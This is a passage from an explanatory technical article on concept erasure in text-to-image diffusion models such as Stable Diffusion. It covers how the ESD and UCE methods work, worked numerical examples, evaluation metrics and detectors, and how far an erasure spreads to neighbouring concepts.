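# Concept unlearning in text-to-image diffusion models: how erasure works, how far it reaches and what it leaves behind

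## How text-to-image models turn words into images, and what erasing a concept means

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, changes a trained model, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as an object, an artist's style, a celebrity's face or nudity. Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of these models whose code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are free to download. Version 1.4 dates from 2022, but it remains the usual test bed because so many erasure papers use it.

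### From noise to picture

A diffusion model is a neural network trained on a single task, predicting the noise in an image. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains, and the network has to predict the noise that was added. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that, and repeats the step on the slightly cleaner result until a picture is left. A different starting noise gives a different picture from the same prompt.

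Doing this on full-size pixels is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training cost of the strongest pixel-based models at hundreds of GPU-days, and moved the process into a smaller space. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns its job beforehand, compresses an image into a compact grid of numbers called the latent and expands it back again. With a compression factor of 8, an image 512 pixels on a side becomes a grid 64 on a side. The noise goes into the latent, and training minimises

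$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predicted by the network with weights $\theta$. In Stable Diffusion that network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it. The decoder turns the latent into pixels only at the end.

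The prompt gets in through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion typically borrows the encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with images. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector per token, and these vectors together are the text embedding. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then carry the embedding into the image:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

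The term $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal description of the unfinished image, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ are learned matrices. Every location in the image supplies a query, and every token supplies a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives that location the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a horse on a beach", the locations where a horse is taking shape put most of their weight on the token "horse" and so receive mostly its value vector. The text enters the layer only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so these two matrices are a natural place to intervene. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) rewrite them in UCE, the method introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*.

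One more ingredient decides how strongly the prompt counts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train the network with the condition left blank at random, so that it learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

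The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale, which Ho and Salimans write as $w = \alpha - 1$. The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha = 1$ the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and larger values push further in the same direction. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used 7.5 for the image-quality tests in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. A high scale makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

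The bracket also has a probabilistic interpretation, in which it points towards images that make the prompt easier to guess. Ho and Salimans note, however, that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any actual classifier. Reversing the bracket's sign makes it point away from the prompt, and ESD, the fine-tuning method for erasure by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, trains a model to follow that reversed signal.

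### What counts as a concept

Removing "horse" from a model could mean removing the word, its embedding, or the set of all horse images. The embedding is a vector that changes with the words before it. The images include those a model might draw for "a jockey at the finishing line" or "a cavalry charge", prompts that don't contain the word. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) treats a concept as a region of the model's representations that depends on context. It supports this with a perturbation test in which the model still generated the concept with high probability after noise was added to the text embedding. An edit aimed at one vector may therefore miss the vectors around it.

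A text-to-image model can produce nudity from a prompt that contains no explicit words. The I2P benchmark consists of 4,703 prompts written by real users, and many have no explicit term in them, so blocking the word "nude" would not have stopped those prompts. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran the benchmark through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an automatic detector called NudeNet counted 796 images with exposed body parts.

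Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of a concept. In practice, researchers define a concept by a set of prompts that describe it and a detector that determines whether it appears in the resulting image. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) formalizes this. If $G$ is the erased model, $F$ a recognition model and $c^\star$ the concept to remove, then $F(G(q)) \neq c^\star$ should hold for any prompt $q$ that contains $c^\star$.

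A claim that a method "erases Mickey Mouse" means little without knowing which prompts were used to test it. For concepts other than nudity, Moon and colleagues found that the papers introducing the main erasure methods tested each concept with between 1 and 50 prompts. They consider "a photo of {concept}" unrealistic because users write elaborate prompts and can name the same thing by a synonym. Their benchmark uses about 10,000 prompts per concept written by a language model, plus 5,000 translations into other languages and 1,000 adversarial prompts.

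Erasing "vehicle" should presumably erase "red car" too, because a red car is a vehicle. It should leave "traffic light" alone, because a traffic light is not a vehicle, even though it appears in the same streets. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* to define which concepts an erasure should remove and which it should keep. They arrange concepts in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "car" above "red car". The erase set contains the target concept, which is the one to erase, and everything below it in the tree. The preserve set contains everything else. Both sets depend on the target, so "bus" is in the erase set when the target is "vehicle" but in the preserve set when the target is "car". In the second case "bus" is a neighbour concept, meaning one that is close to the target but should survive.

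Most methods also need a concept to replace the target, called the anchor concept. It can be the empty prompt, a generic phrase such as "a photo", a broader category ("dog" for "English springer") or a similar object. Some papers, including *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), use "target concept" to mean the replacement rather than the concept being erased.

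A concept tree makes it clear what counts as a car, but it is less clear about a toy car or a car-shaped cake, and it hardly helps with an artist's style. Saha and colleagues test only 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, varied by size, colour and material, because recognition models can verify these. They use 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in total. Moon and colleagues leave out everyday objects, arguing that nobody would realistically want a generator that cannot draw a car, and instead test characters, celebrities, styles and unsafe content. The concepts that are easy to measure are therefore mostly not the ones anyone needs to remove, and applying results from one kind to the other requires some caution.

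*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states the goal more abstractly. For a prompt that contains the target, the erased model's images should have no overlap with the original model's. For any other prompt, they should stay within the range of the original's images, or at least exceed some threshold of similarity to them. Taken literally, the forgetting condition is odd, because a model meant to forget horses could satisfy it by drawing only horses that the original would never have drawn. Liu and colleagues present these conditions as ideals and use detectors as a practical substitute.

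### Why edit a finished model

Alternatives to erasing a concept include checking the output and cleaning the training data. Stable Diffusion's first release came with a filter that returns a black image when it detects unsafe content, but users can switch it off because the code is public. Guidance that steers each generation away from a concept can also be switched off once the weights are public, so it makes more sense when a company runs the model on its own servers. SAFREE, which alters the prompt's embedding at run time, is one such method.

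Cleaning the data means training the model again. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images and retrained, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the same 4,703 prompts, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts, a little over half the figure for version 1.4. Filtering can also have side effects that are hard to predict. Removing one kind of unwanted content can expose another, and removing toxic material can introduce new biases. Each training run takes so much computation that nobody can try many variants to find out which change in the data caused which change in the images.

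Editing a trained model's weights is quick by comparison and leaves no separate filter to disable. The definition above does not distinguish between removing the concept from the model and only stopping the model from generating it under the tested prompts.

The name "unlearning" is also used for an older task, removing the influence of particular training examples. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) calls this data unlearning and gives the example of a request to delete one face image under the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Data unlearning succeeds if the model behaves as if the photo had never been in the training set, which one could in principle check by retraining without it and comparing the results. That check isn't available for "horse" or "nudity", because nobody has a list of the images to leave out. Gandikota,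 Materzyńska and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown part of its data, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) notes that a model can generate problematic images that were never in the training set. Removing the influence of one horse photo doesn't stop a model from drawing horses, and a model that no longer draws them may still carry traces of every horse photo in its training data.

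### Measuring what went and what stayed

An erasure can fail by leaving the target in place or by damaging something else, and each failure needs its own numbers.

To measure suppression, researchers prompt the erased model for the target concept and calculate the share of images in which a detector finds it. Saha and colleagues call this target accuracy, and lower is better. Similar names can refer to opposite measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) defines an "erasure success rate" that counts the images still showing the concept, so lower is again better. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses an "erasure rate" that counts the images without the concept, so higher is better. A separate attack success rate measures how often the concept returns when someone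 attacks the erased model, for instance with prompts optimised to revive it.

These rates are meaningful only when compared with the unedited model's. In tests by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable cassette player for just 15.6% of the prompts that named one, so a low score after erasing that concept is a small achievement. A prompt that looks safe with one starting noise may also bring the concept back with another, and *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) shows that evaluation with fixed noise can miss such failures.

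The same count over the preserve set gives preserve accuracy, where higher is better. Most papers also report two general measures, usually computed on images generated from captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower value means more realistic output overall. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its prompt, and it measures how well the two match.

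FID and CLIP score reveal little about damage to concepts close to the erased one. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased nudity with the weakest setting of their method, FID improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68. They suggest this may be because COCO lacks nudity. But in a separate test, the same setting cut classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. A paper that reports only FID and CLIP score can miss this damage. If the damage clusters near the target (the pattern known as locality), averaging over thousands of unrelated captions will dilute it further.

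Every count also depends on a detector. For common objects, the standard choice is ResNet-50, an image classifier for the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset. It needs no setup but covers only those classes, and papers differ on what counts as a hit. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues accept only the classifier's top prediction. Bui and colleagues, who generate 500 images per concept, mainly count a hit if the concept is among the top five, so a poor likeness is more likely to count.

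CLIP can classify images using arbitrary labels by picking the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. Visual question answering is even more flexible because a vision-language model can answer a question about the picture, such as "Is there a vehicle in the image?" An evaluator can therefore erase "vehicle", prompt for "car", and check whether a vehicle appears. The choice of detector hardly matters for simple objects. When Saha and colleagues scored the unedited model's images with CLIP and three question-answering models, all four results were near 92% and within about a point of each other. Styles and characters are harder to detect. The vision-language detectors that Moon and colleagues tested were right for 83 to 85% of images of Disney characters and 76 to 83% of images in artistic styles. If a detector were 80% accurate both on images with a style and on images without it,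 it would wrongly detect the style in a fifth of the images from a model that had lost it completely.

Detection results vary most between detectors for nudity. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose the cut-off. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* sets it at 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. *VisualErase* (2026) lists armour, covered people and puppet characters among the images NudeNet wrongly flags. *TEA* (2026) tested images that FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, made from one set of adversarial prompts before any erasure. NudeNet detected nudity in 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for safety assessment, rated 11.5% unsafe.

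Some of that gap may come from different standards for how explicit an image must be, so it does not prove that NudeNet is wrong every time. But it does make nudity rates incomparable between papers that use different detectors or cut-offs. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) addresses this by adding a multimodal language model as a second judge. Even a reliable low rate does not show what the model generates instead of nudity, since a model that produced a grey blur for every risky prompt would score perfectly on suppression.

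## Erasure by fine-tuning: ESD

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) reverses the guidance that normally steers an image towards its prompt and trains the result into the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues needed no outside images, only a short phrase naming the target concept and a thousand small updates. Many later methods reuse its loss. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) call the loss a central building block of erasure by fine-tuning and apply it to newer models built quite differently from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

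### The loss

On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues describe the goal in terms of probabilities. The edited model should make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the target $c$:

$$p_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\theta^*}(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The star marks the original model, and $\eta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. A diffusion model never computes these probabilities. Its noise prediction does, however, approximate the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, up to a negative factor that depends on the noise level. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule then replaces the unknown $p_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ with something the model can compute, the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. That gives the training target:

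$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(x,t) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon^*(x,c,t) - \epsilon^*(x,t)\right]$$

ESD minimises the squared distance between this target and the edited model's own prediction:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\epsilon^*(x,t)$ is the original model's prediction for the empty prompt. The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance, but the minus sign in front of it steers the prediction away from the concept. Training can change only $\epsilon_\theta(x,c,t)$.

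Erasure is meant to apply to every image the model might generate, whatever the prompt, but the loss trains the model's prediction for only one prompt, $c$. Any change in its predictions for other prompts, including the empty one, is a by-product.

### The training loop

Training uses two copies of the U-Net. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, and the other is the student that will become the erased model. Each update has four steps:

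1. The student starts from random noise and denoises it with the target phrase as its prompt, stopping at a randomly chosen point. The half-finished result is $x$.
2. The teacher predicts the noise in $x$ twice, once with the phrase and once with the empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into the target.
3. The student predicts the noise in $x$ once, with the phrase.
4. The optimiser adjusts the student's weights slightly to bring its prediction closer to the target.

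Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 updates, using one image per update and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In a copy of the training script, *train esd class*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the student generates its training images with a guidance scale of 3 and up to 50 denoising steps. Because the student generates these images itself, they should show the concept less and less as training goes on.

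At the first update the two copies are identical, so the student's prediction differs from the target by $(1+\eta)$ times the bracket, and the update pushes the prediction directly away from the concept. Ziv and Sharif note that this stays roughly true for most of a short run, because the student has not yet moved far from the teacher.

### A worked example

A noise prediction for a 512-pixel image contains 16,384 numbers, but one of them is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the teacher predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.6 for "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the target is

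$$0.2 - 1 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = -0.2$$

Now suppose training succeeds, so that the student predicts −0.2 for "Van Gogh", and its prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.2. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the two models give

$$\text{original: } 0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 3.2 \qquad \text{erased: } 0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.2 - 0.2) = -2.8$$

The edit moved the raw prediction by 0.8, and guidance amplified that to a change of 6 in the guided value. This result depends on the empty-prompt prediction staying where it was, which the loss does not enforce. If it had also drifted to −0.2, the two predictions would be equal and the guided value would be −0.2.

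In the same example, the target falls to −1.0 at $\eta = 3$. At $\eta = 0$ it is 0.2, and the model treats "Van Gogh" as if the prompt were empty. Some later papers describe ESD as if it worked this way. *EMMA* (2025) says it remaps the target concept to a blank prompt, and *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) groups it with methods that imitate the output for a neutral phrase. The published method instead pushes the target past the neutral prediction, away from the concept. The Hugging Face script does contain a disabled line for the $\eta = 0$ version, with a programmer's comment that it "works the best".

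### ESD-x and ESD-u

The effect of the loss depends on which weights the optimiser updates. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the U-Net. ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention, mainly self-attention and convolutions. In the script, ESD-u also excludes the final output layer and the layers that process the time step. A number at the end of the name gives $\eta$, so ESD-u-3 uses $\eta = 3$.

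Later descriptions are often wrong here too. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as fine-tuning all parameters, but that is a separate option in the script. *EMMA* describes all of ESD as an edit to cross-attention. Settings also vary. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for 200 updates per concept at ten times the original learning rate. Results labelled "ESD" in a recent comparison may therefore be poor evidence of how the method performs as first published.

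ESD-u can act on a concept that the prompt never mentions because the layers it changes do not take the prompt as input. Self-attention lets each location in the unfinished image draw on the other locations. As a car forms, these layers process car-like features whether the prompt said "car" or "rush hour in Manhattan". Gandikota and colleagues illustrated this with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Self-attention contributed to the car's features in both, while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. The prompt affects the computation in the layers that ESD-u trains only through the image features it produces, so changes made to erase "nudity" carry over to any prompt that produces similar features.

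That breadth is a disadvantage for artistic styles. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase "Van Gogh", images in the style of many other artists also lost parts of his style. ESD-x mostly changed images whose prompts named him. They therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the second recommendation. It argues that removing nudity does not require training outside cross-attention, and suggests that reversed guidance may be a poor training target, since run-time methods based on the same idea also have difficulty reducing nudity below a certain level. The original measurements favour ESD-u. On the sexual-content prompts of the I2P benchmark, classifiers flagged 35% of the unedited model's images as inappropriate, against 23% for ESD-x-3 and 16% for ESD-u-1. But both variants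 use the disputed training target, so this comparison can't show how well cross-attention edits would work with a different one.

### Why the effect spreads to other phrases

ESD trains on one phrase, yet the edited model also responds differently to phrases it never saw in training. One cause is that every prompt passes through the same weights. Take a single value matrix $W$ in a cross-attention layer, which turns a token's embedding $c$ into the output $Wc$. A plain gradient step on that token changes the matrix by $\Delta W = -\lambda\, g\, c^{\top}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. For another token with embedding $c'$, the output then changes by

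$$\Delta W\, c' = -\lambda\, g\,(c^{\top} c')$$

The second token gets the same change as the first, scaled by how well the two embeddings align. If $c^{\top}c'$ is 90% of $c^{\top}c$, the second token gets 90% of the change. This is only a sketch, because real training involves several tokens, many layers and an optimiser that rescales each step. But it shows why an edit to "Van Gogh" would change "Vincent's Starry Night" more than "bicycle".

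It may well affect "bicycle" too. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) notes that text embeddings share a large common component, so an edit along one embedding also suppresses the response to unrelated prompts unless something counteracts this. The paper is discussing methods that solve for new weights directly, but the argument also applies to gradient steps. For ESD-u, the relevant overlap is between image features instead of embeddings. This would fit the observation in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* that erasing "nudity" lowers the quality of images of "woman" and "person".

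The ESD loss has no term to counteract any of this. It uses only the target phrase and the empty prompt, and only the teacher receives the empty prompt. Erasing "cat" can therefore ruin "dog" without increasing the loss.

The spread is useful when it reaches other names for the target. In a small test, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. They conclude that the method responds to meaning rather than to particular words. The result only partly supports this, because the tower still appeared about half as often as before.

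*CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD-x on 20 object concepts. The recognition rate fell from 83% to 3% for the targets, from 92% to 40% for synonyms and variants that should also have been erased, and from 81% to 70% for similar concepts that should have been preserved. The original ESD experiments used ESD-u for objects, so these results are for the narrower variant.

### The original experiments

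Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on styles, nudity and objects in 2023, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. For styles, they used ESD-x to erase four artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They compared it with two methods that don't change the model's weights: Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers away from a concept during generation, and a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the artist's name. Thirteen people each gave about 170 ratings. They looked at five real works by an artist, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another image was by the same person.

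| Source of the image | Rating when this artist was erased | Rating when another artist was erased |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16), while the artists' own works scored only 3.85. ESD-x removed the most and disturbed other styles the least. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that it does not interfere with other styles, but the ratings for those styles fell from 3.21 to 2.92, which suggests some interference, although the error margins just overlap. A rating of 1.12 for the erased style shows that people no longer recognised the artist, but a badly drawn image would also score low.

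Fine-tuning with ESD-u on the single word "nudity" at $\eta = 1$ reduced the number of images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Raising $\eta$ to 3 and then 10 increased the reduction to 88% and 92%, but the loss of classification accuracy on ordinary objects also grew, from 7% to 14% and 34%.

Erasing "nudity" also lowered the share of inappropriate images for I2P prompts about other subjects, from 34% to 16% for harassment and from 43% to 37% for violence. Part of the drop may reflect less nudity in those images, because the classifier flagged images for nudity as well as for other inappropriate content.

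The object test used ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, which later served to compare ESD with UCE. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, and generated 500 images per class from each. On average, the classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, and on the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. The averages hide large differences:

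| Erased class | Accuracy on it, before and after | Accuracy on the other nine, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |

Erasing "French horn" removed it almost completely and did the most damage to the other nine classes. Erasing "church" did the least damage, and the model still drew churches, though it tended to leave off the crosses. Parachutes lost their ribs. The other nine classes are not closely related to the erased one (a golf ball has little in common with a French horn), so ESD-u's damage in this test reached well beyond neighbouring concepts.

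### How far the evidence for permanence goes

Gandikota and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that ESD removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere they write only that it is difficult to circumvent, which is closer to what they tested. An ESD model has no filter to switch off, but they measured removal only by prompting the finished model with ordinary text. They did not search for prompts that bring a concept back, or retrain or alter the edited weights, as someone with access to them could.

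Later work contradicts the strong version of the claim. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning after release can weaken or even reverse an erasure. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Gandikota and David Bau from the original ESD team, classifies both variants as avoiding a concept while traces of it remain in the model.

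## Erasure by solving for new weights: UCE

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues introduced Unified Concept Editing (UCE) in 2023, after ESD. UCE needs no training. It changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, using a formula that gives the new matrices directly. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that UCE took 1.2 seconds on a single graphics card, while ESD took 3,720 seconds, just over an hour.

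### The objective and its solution

ESD has to generate partly denoised images because its loss compares noise predictions. The key and value matrices take only text as input, so each one produces the same output for a given token embedding at every denoising step, whatever the image looks like. Changing what "Van Gogh" contributes to an image therefore only requires changing what these matrices output for one input vector, which can be done without generating any images.

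Let $W$ be one of these matrices, $\hat W$ its replacement and $c$ the embedding of a target concept. UCE needs a desired output $v^*$ for $c$, which is normally the output that $W$ gives for an anchor concept. Gandikota and colleagues use a general word such as "art" as the anchor for an artist's style, and the empty prompt for nudity. If a name has several tokens, they match its last token with the last token of the anchor. With a list $E$ of targets and a list $P$ of concepts to protect, UCE chooses the $\hat W$ that minimises

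$$\sum_{c \in E} \|\hat W c - v^*\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{p \in P} \|\hat W p - W p\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\hat W - W\|^2$$

The sum over $E$ is small when the targets produce their new outputs, the sum over $P$ is small when the protected concepts still produce their old ones, and the $\lambda$ term limits the overall change. $E$ and $P$ contain only the phrases the user typed in. To erase "car", a user might put just that word in $E$, although the erase set also includes "red car" and every other kind of car.

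Each term is the square of something linear in $\hat W$, so the objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Setting its derivative to zero gives that point exactly:

$$\hat W = \left(\sum_{c \in E} v^* c^{\top} + \sum_{p \in P} W p\,p^{\top} + \lambda W\right)\left(\sum_{c \in E} c\,c^{\top} + \sum_{p \in P} p\,p^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with a key matrix and a value matrix, so UCE solves this 32 times. These matrices together hold about 2.2% of the U-Net's parameters.

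The main text of the UCE paper omits the $\lambda$ term from the objective. The term ensures that the inverse exists. Without it, the embeddings inside the inverse would have to span this model's whole 768-dimensional embedding space, which takes at least 768 embeddings. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also protect every coordinate axis of the space, which amounts to adding $\lambda I$. Gong and colleagues give the protected concepts a separate weight and set both that weight and $\lambda$ to 0.1.

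### TIME and the uniform penalty

Without protected concepts, UCE's formula reduces to that of an older method, TIME. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open, for example to make roses blue by default. Orgad and Belinkov later worked on UCE. TIME restrains its edits only through $\lambda$, which penalises a change equally in every direction of the embedding space, whether or not a real concept lies there.

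Orgad and colleagues tested how far such edits spread by making 104 separate edits, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". For each one, they tested related prompts that should follow the edit, such as "a puppy", and neighbouring prompts that should not, such as "a cat" or "a wolf". The share of images from related prompts that had the new attribute rose from 12% to 69%, but the share of images from neighbouring prompts that CLIP classified as unedited fell from 90% to 68%. When they applied 82 edits to one model at once, the share for neighbouring prompts fell to 47%.

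Increasing $\lambda$ does little to help. In a smaller test with eight edits, the share of intact neighbours and the share of related images that followed the edit both stayed between 62% and 68% as $\lambda$ went from 0.01 to 100. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the share of intact neighbours rose to 75%, but only 33% of the related images still followed the edit. Real embeddings are evidently long vectors, so $\lambda$ has an effect only when it is very large, and it then weakens the edit for puppies as well as for cats. UCE's list $P$ is meant to preserve the matrix's effect on chosen concepts while leaving it free to change for others.

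### How far a single edit reaches

For one target, the published solution also determines what happens to every other phrase. Write the new matrix as $\hat W = W + \Delta$ and collect everything that resists the edit in one matrix:

$$K = \lambda I + \sum_{p \in P} p\,p^{\top}$$

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, express UCE's solution as an update of this kind. With a single target it becomes

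$$\Delta = (v^* - Wc)\; c^{\top}\left(K + c\,c^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after adding a product of two vectors, simplifies the right-hand part to $c^{\top}K^{-1}/(1 + c^{\top}K^{-1}c)$. Multiplying the update by any other embedding $c'$ then gives the change in that embedding's output:

$$\Delta c' = s(c')\,(v^* - Wc), \qquad s(c') = \frac{c^{\top}K^{-1}c'}{1 + c^{\top}K^{-1}c}$$

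The UCE paper does not state this result, but it follows from the paper's formula without further assumptions. All outputs shift in the same direction, from the target's old output toward its new one, and $s(c')$ is the fraction of that distance that the output for $c'$ moves. Erasing "cat" therefore shifts the output for "dog" by part of the difference between "cat" and the anchor, but doesn't turn "dog" into the anchor. If the anchor is the empty prompt, that difference presumably includes much of what cats and dogs have in common.

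With no protected concepts, $s(c')$ reduces to $c^{\top}c'/(\lambda + c^{\top}c)$. This depends on the alignment of $c$ and $c'$ in the same way as the gradient step sketched for ESD, so erasure spreads to similar phrases for the same reason whether the weights are trained or solved for exactly. UCE differs in that its user can reduce the effect in chosen directions through $K^{-1}$.

### A worked example

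A two-dimensional example shows what protection does. It uses $\lambda = 0.1$, a target at $c = (1, 0)$ and a neighbour at $p = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both vectors have length 1, so a $\lambda$ of 0.1 makes a noticeable difference here, unlike in a real model. A paraphrase of the target lies halfway between them in angle, at about $(0.95, 0.32)$.

Without protection, $K^{-1}$ is 10 times the identity matrix, and the target's shift is $10/(1+10) = 0.91$. Protecting the neighbour changes the matrix to

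$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c^{\top}K^{-1} \approx (4.18,\; -4.36)$$

and the target's shift becomes $4.18/(1 + 4.18) = 0.81$. The other values follow in the same way:

| Embedding | Shift without protection | Shift with the neighbour protected |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Protecting the neighbour reduces its shift by four fifths and weakens the erasure of the target only slightly. The paraphrase is affected more. Without protection, its output moved almost as far as the target's, but now it moves only half the distance, because part of the paraphrase points in the direction that protection keeps fixed. Someone who erases "cat" and protects "dog" may therefore weaken the erasure for any description of a cat that happens to resemble a dog.

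Protecting $p$ has the opposite effect on the other side of the target, where it raises the shift of a paraphrase at $(0.95, -0.32)$ from 0.86 to 1.03. The shift of an unprotected neighbour at $(0.8, -0.6)$ rises even more, from 0.73 to 1.15, and is now larger than the target's own. Protecting that neighbour too reduces the shift of both neighbours to 0.34, but it also reduces the target's to 0.42. This is because the target is then a combination of two protected vectors, and a linear map can't change its output much while keeping theirs nearly fixed.

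A two-dimensional example exaggerates these conflicts, because a target has far more room to differ from its neighbours in 768 dimensions. The formula shows only that a conflict arises whenever a paraphrase lies towards a protected concept, and whether a given paraphrase does so depends on the text encoder.

The shift also has no cutoff distance. Because $s(c')$ is linear in $c'$, it changes evenly along a straight line from one embedding to another. Any threshold in the images must come from later steps. The shifted keys go through a softmax, the rest of the U-Net processes the result, guidance amplifies it, and the sampler repeats all this at every denoising step. A detector then classifies the finished image as a yes or a no. A shift of 0.5 could therefore leave a recognizable cat or no cat at all, so the fall-off has to be measured in generated images.

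### Objects

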